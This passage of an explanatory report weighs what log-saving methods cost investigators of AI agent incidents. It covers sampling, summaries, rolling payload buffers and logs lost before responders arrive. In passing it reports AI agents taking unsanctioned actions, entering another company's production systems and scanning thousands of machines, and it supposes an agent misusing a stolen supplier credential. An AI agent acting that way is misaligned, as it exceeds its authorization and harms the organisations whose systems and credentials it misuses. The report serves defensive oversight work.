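### What each saving costs an investigator

Deduplication removes almost no evidence. The other common ways to save money give up more:

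| Method | What the operator saves | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Most of the space for long conversations | Very little, if backups exist |
| Cheaper tiers | Part of the monthly storage cost | Time, and quick searches over the whole period |
| Sampling | 99% of the volume, if it keeps 1 run in 100 | Most rare events |
| Hourly totals | Most of the volume | Exact times, the order of events, single requests |
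| Payloads only after an alert | Nearly all payload storage | The content of everything before the alert |

Moving old records to a cheaper tier is usually a good choice, because the records survive. The retrieval delay matters most when an investigator doesn't know where to look. If the retailer learns that someone used a stolen key and wants to find where the key first appears, it may have to retrieve and search the entire archive. For the proxy log, that would cost $18 at the assumed rates, so the main obstacle is the wait.

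Random sampling can reveal activity that makes many requests, but it usually misses activity that makes only a few. If the operator keeps one request in 100, a scan of 9,000 machines, like the one by Anthropic's research model, would leave about 90 entries, while an upload that took five requests would have only about a 5% chance of leaving any. The credential thefts in the 2026 incidents often needed only a few small requests. It would be better to keep every refused request and every connection to a new destination, and sample only the routine ones. This can still miss misuse of a service that the agent contacts every day.

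Hourly totals save space by replacing individual entries with sums, such as 40 requests and 160 megabytes to the supplier's file store between 14:00 and 15:00. An analyst could still notice a large upload, but couldn't match it to a step in the transcript. Help Net Security reports a similar CISA warning about logs "boiled down into summaries". CISA also advises agencies to treat a language model's output about a log as derived data and keep it linked to the original record. An operator that kept only the model's summary of each run couldn't later check it against the log.

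Recording payloads only after an alert is the cheapest way to capture any, but it misses the most interesting ones, which usually come before the alert. Operators face a similar trade-off when they save on inspection instead of storage. Zhang and colleagues used rules to choose which actions a language model should check. This cut the amount of text the model processed by 69% but lowered the detection rate from 81.5% to 72.8%.

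A rolling buffer recovers part of what is lost. The operator records all payloads, overwrites them after 72 hours, and saves the buffer's contents when an alert arrives. For the 1,000 agents, the buffer holds about 300 gigabytes at a time.

The buffer would help more if the alert came sooner. In the UK test, the alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action, so a 72-hour buffer would have contained nearly everything. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about two and a half days, so if Hugging Face had saved a buffer when it cut them off, the buffer would have covered that time. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the breach of Hugging Face, so its buffer would have overwritten the payloads five days before the alert.

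### Logs that are gone before responders arrive

A written retention period doesn't guarantee that the records exist. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue investigates cases of *shadow AI*, in which employees use AI tools without their employer's approval. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, she says that firewall records of outbound connections to AI services are likely to disappear first. These records are often the clearest evidence of what left the organisation and when, but they are frequently gone by the time her team starts work.

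She doesn't say how many cases there were, and they concern people using AI websites. But an agent's calls to a hosted model go to the same kinds of addresses and pass through the same firewalls, so an operator would lose the same records.

Wityak also finds that organisations misjudge which logs they have. Many times, her team asked a client for logs and was told three days later that the client couldn't find them or had never stored them. Some clients believed they were recording events that they weren't. A written retention policy would have hidden the problem, because everyone would have assumed that the logs existed.

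A log can lose entries before their retention period ends, because many devices overwrite the oldest entries when the disk is full. Suppose a firewall has 10 gigabytes for its log and writes 1 kilobyte per connection, so it can hold 10 million entries. If the office's employees make 200,000 connections a day, the log goes back 50 days. If the company then adds agents that make another 2 million a day, the log goes back only about four and a half days, even though the retention setting is the same. The employees' records are lost early along with the agents'. An operator that introduces agents therefore has to recalculate the space for every log the agents share with other users.

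Even with enough storage space, an organisation has to keep a log long enough for someone to notice the incident, for a warning to reach the organisation, and for the organisation to find the log and stop its deletion. The Medicare portal's operator got its warning after about 12 weeks. If it had kept its logs for 90 days and needed three days to find them, as Wityak's clients did, it would have had less than a week to spare.

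Six months of logs would not have covered Anthropic's January incident, which the company found in August, or the start of the SolarWinds intrusion. The new federal memo's total retention period of twelve months would have covered both, although investigators would have had to fetch the oldest records from an archive.

Logs are deleted oldest first, so when an intrusion is discovered late, the missing entries are usually the ones that show how the intruder got in. For example, an agent might misuse a supplier's credential for 40 days before anyone notices, when the log goes back only 30 days. The investigator would have a detailed record of those 30 days but couldn't see where the agent got the credential or whether it took others from the same place.

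The first step after a suspected incident is therefore to suspend deletion. Wityak also recommends securing the affected computer at once, because evidence in its memory can disappear with the user's next action. An operator that deletes containers after each task needs to stop deleting them for the agents involved, and to ask its cloud provider, model provider and contractors to preserve their records.

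Operators can test all this before an incident by timing how long it takes to retrieve one agent's connections from yesterday, and then from eleven months ago. Help Net Security notes that CISA's guide includes a checklist for this purpose, which covers whether the logs are usable and timely and whether staff can detect when logging has degraded. For agents, the test should also include the record of which container belonged to which run. If the operator keeps its proxy log for a year but that record for only a month, nobody will be able to trace the container addresses in the other eleven months of proxy entries to an agent.
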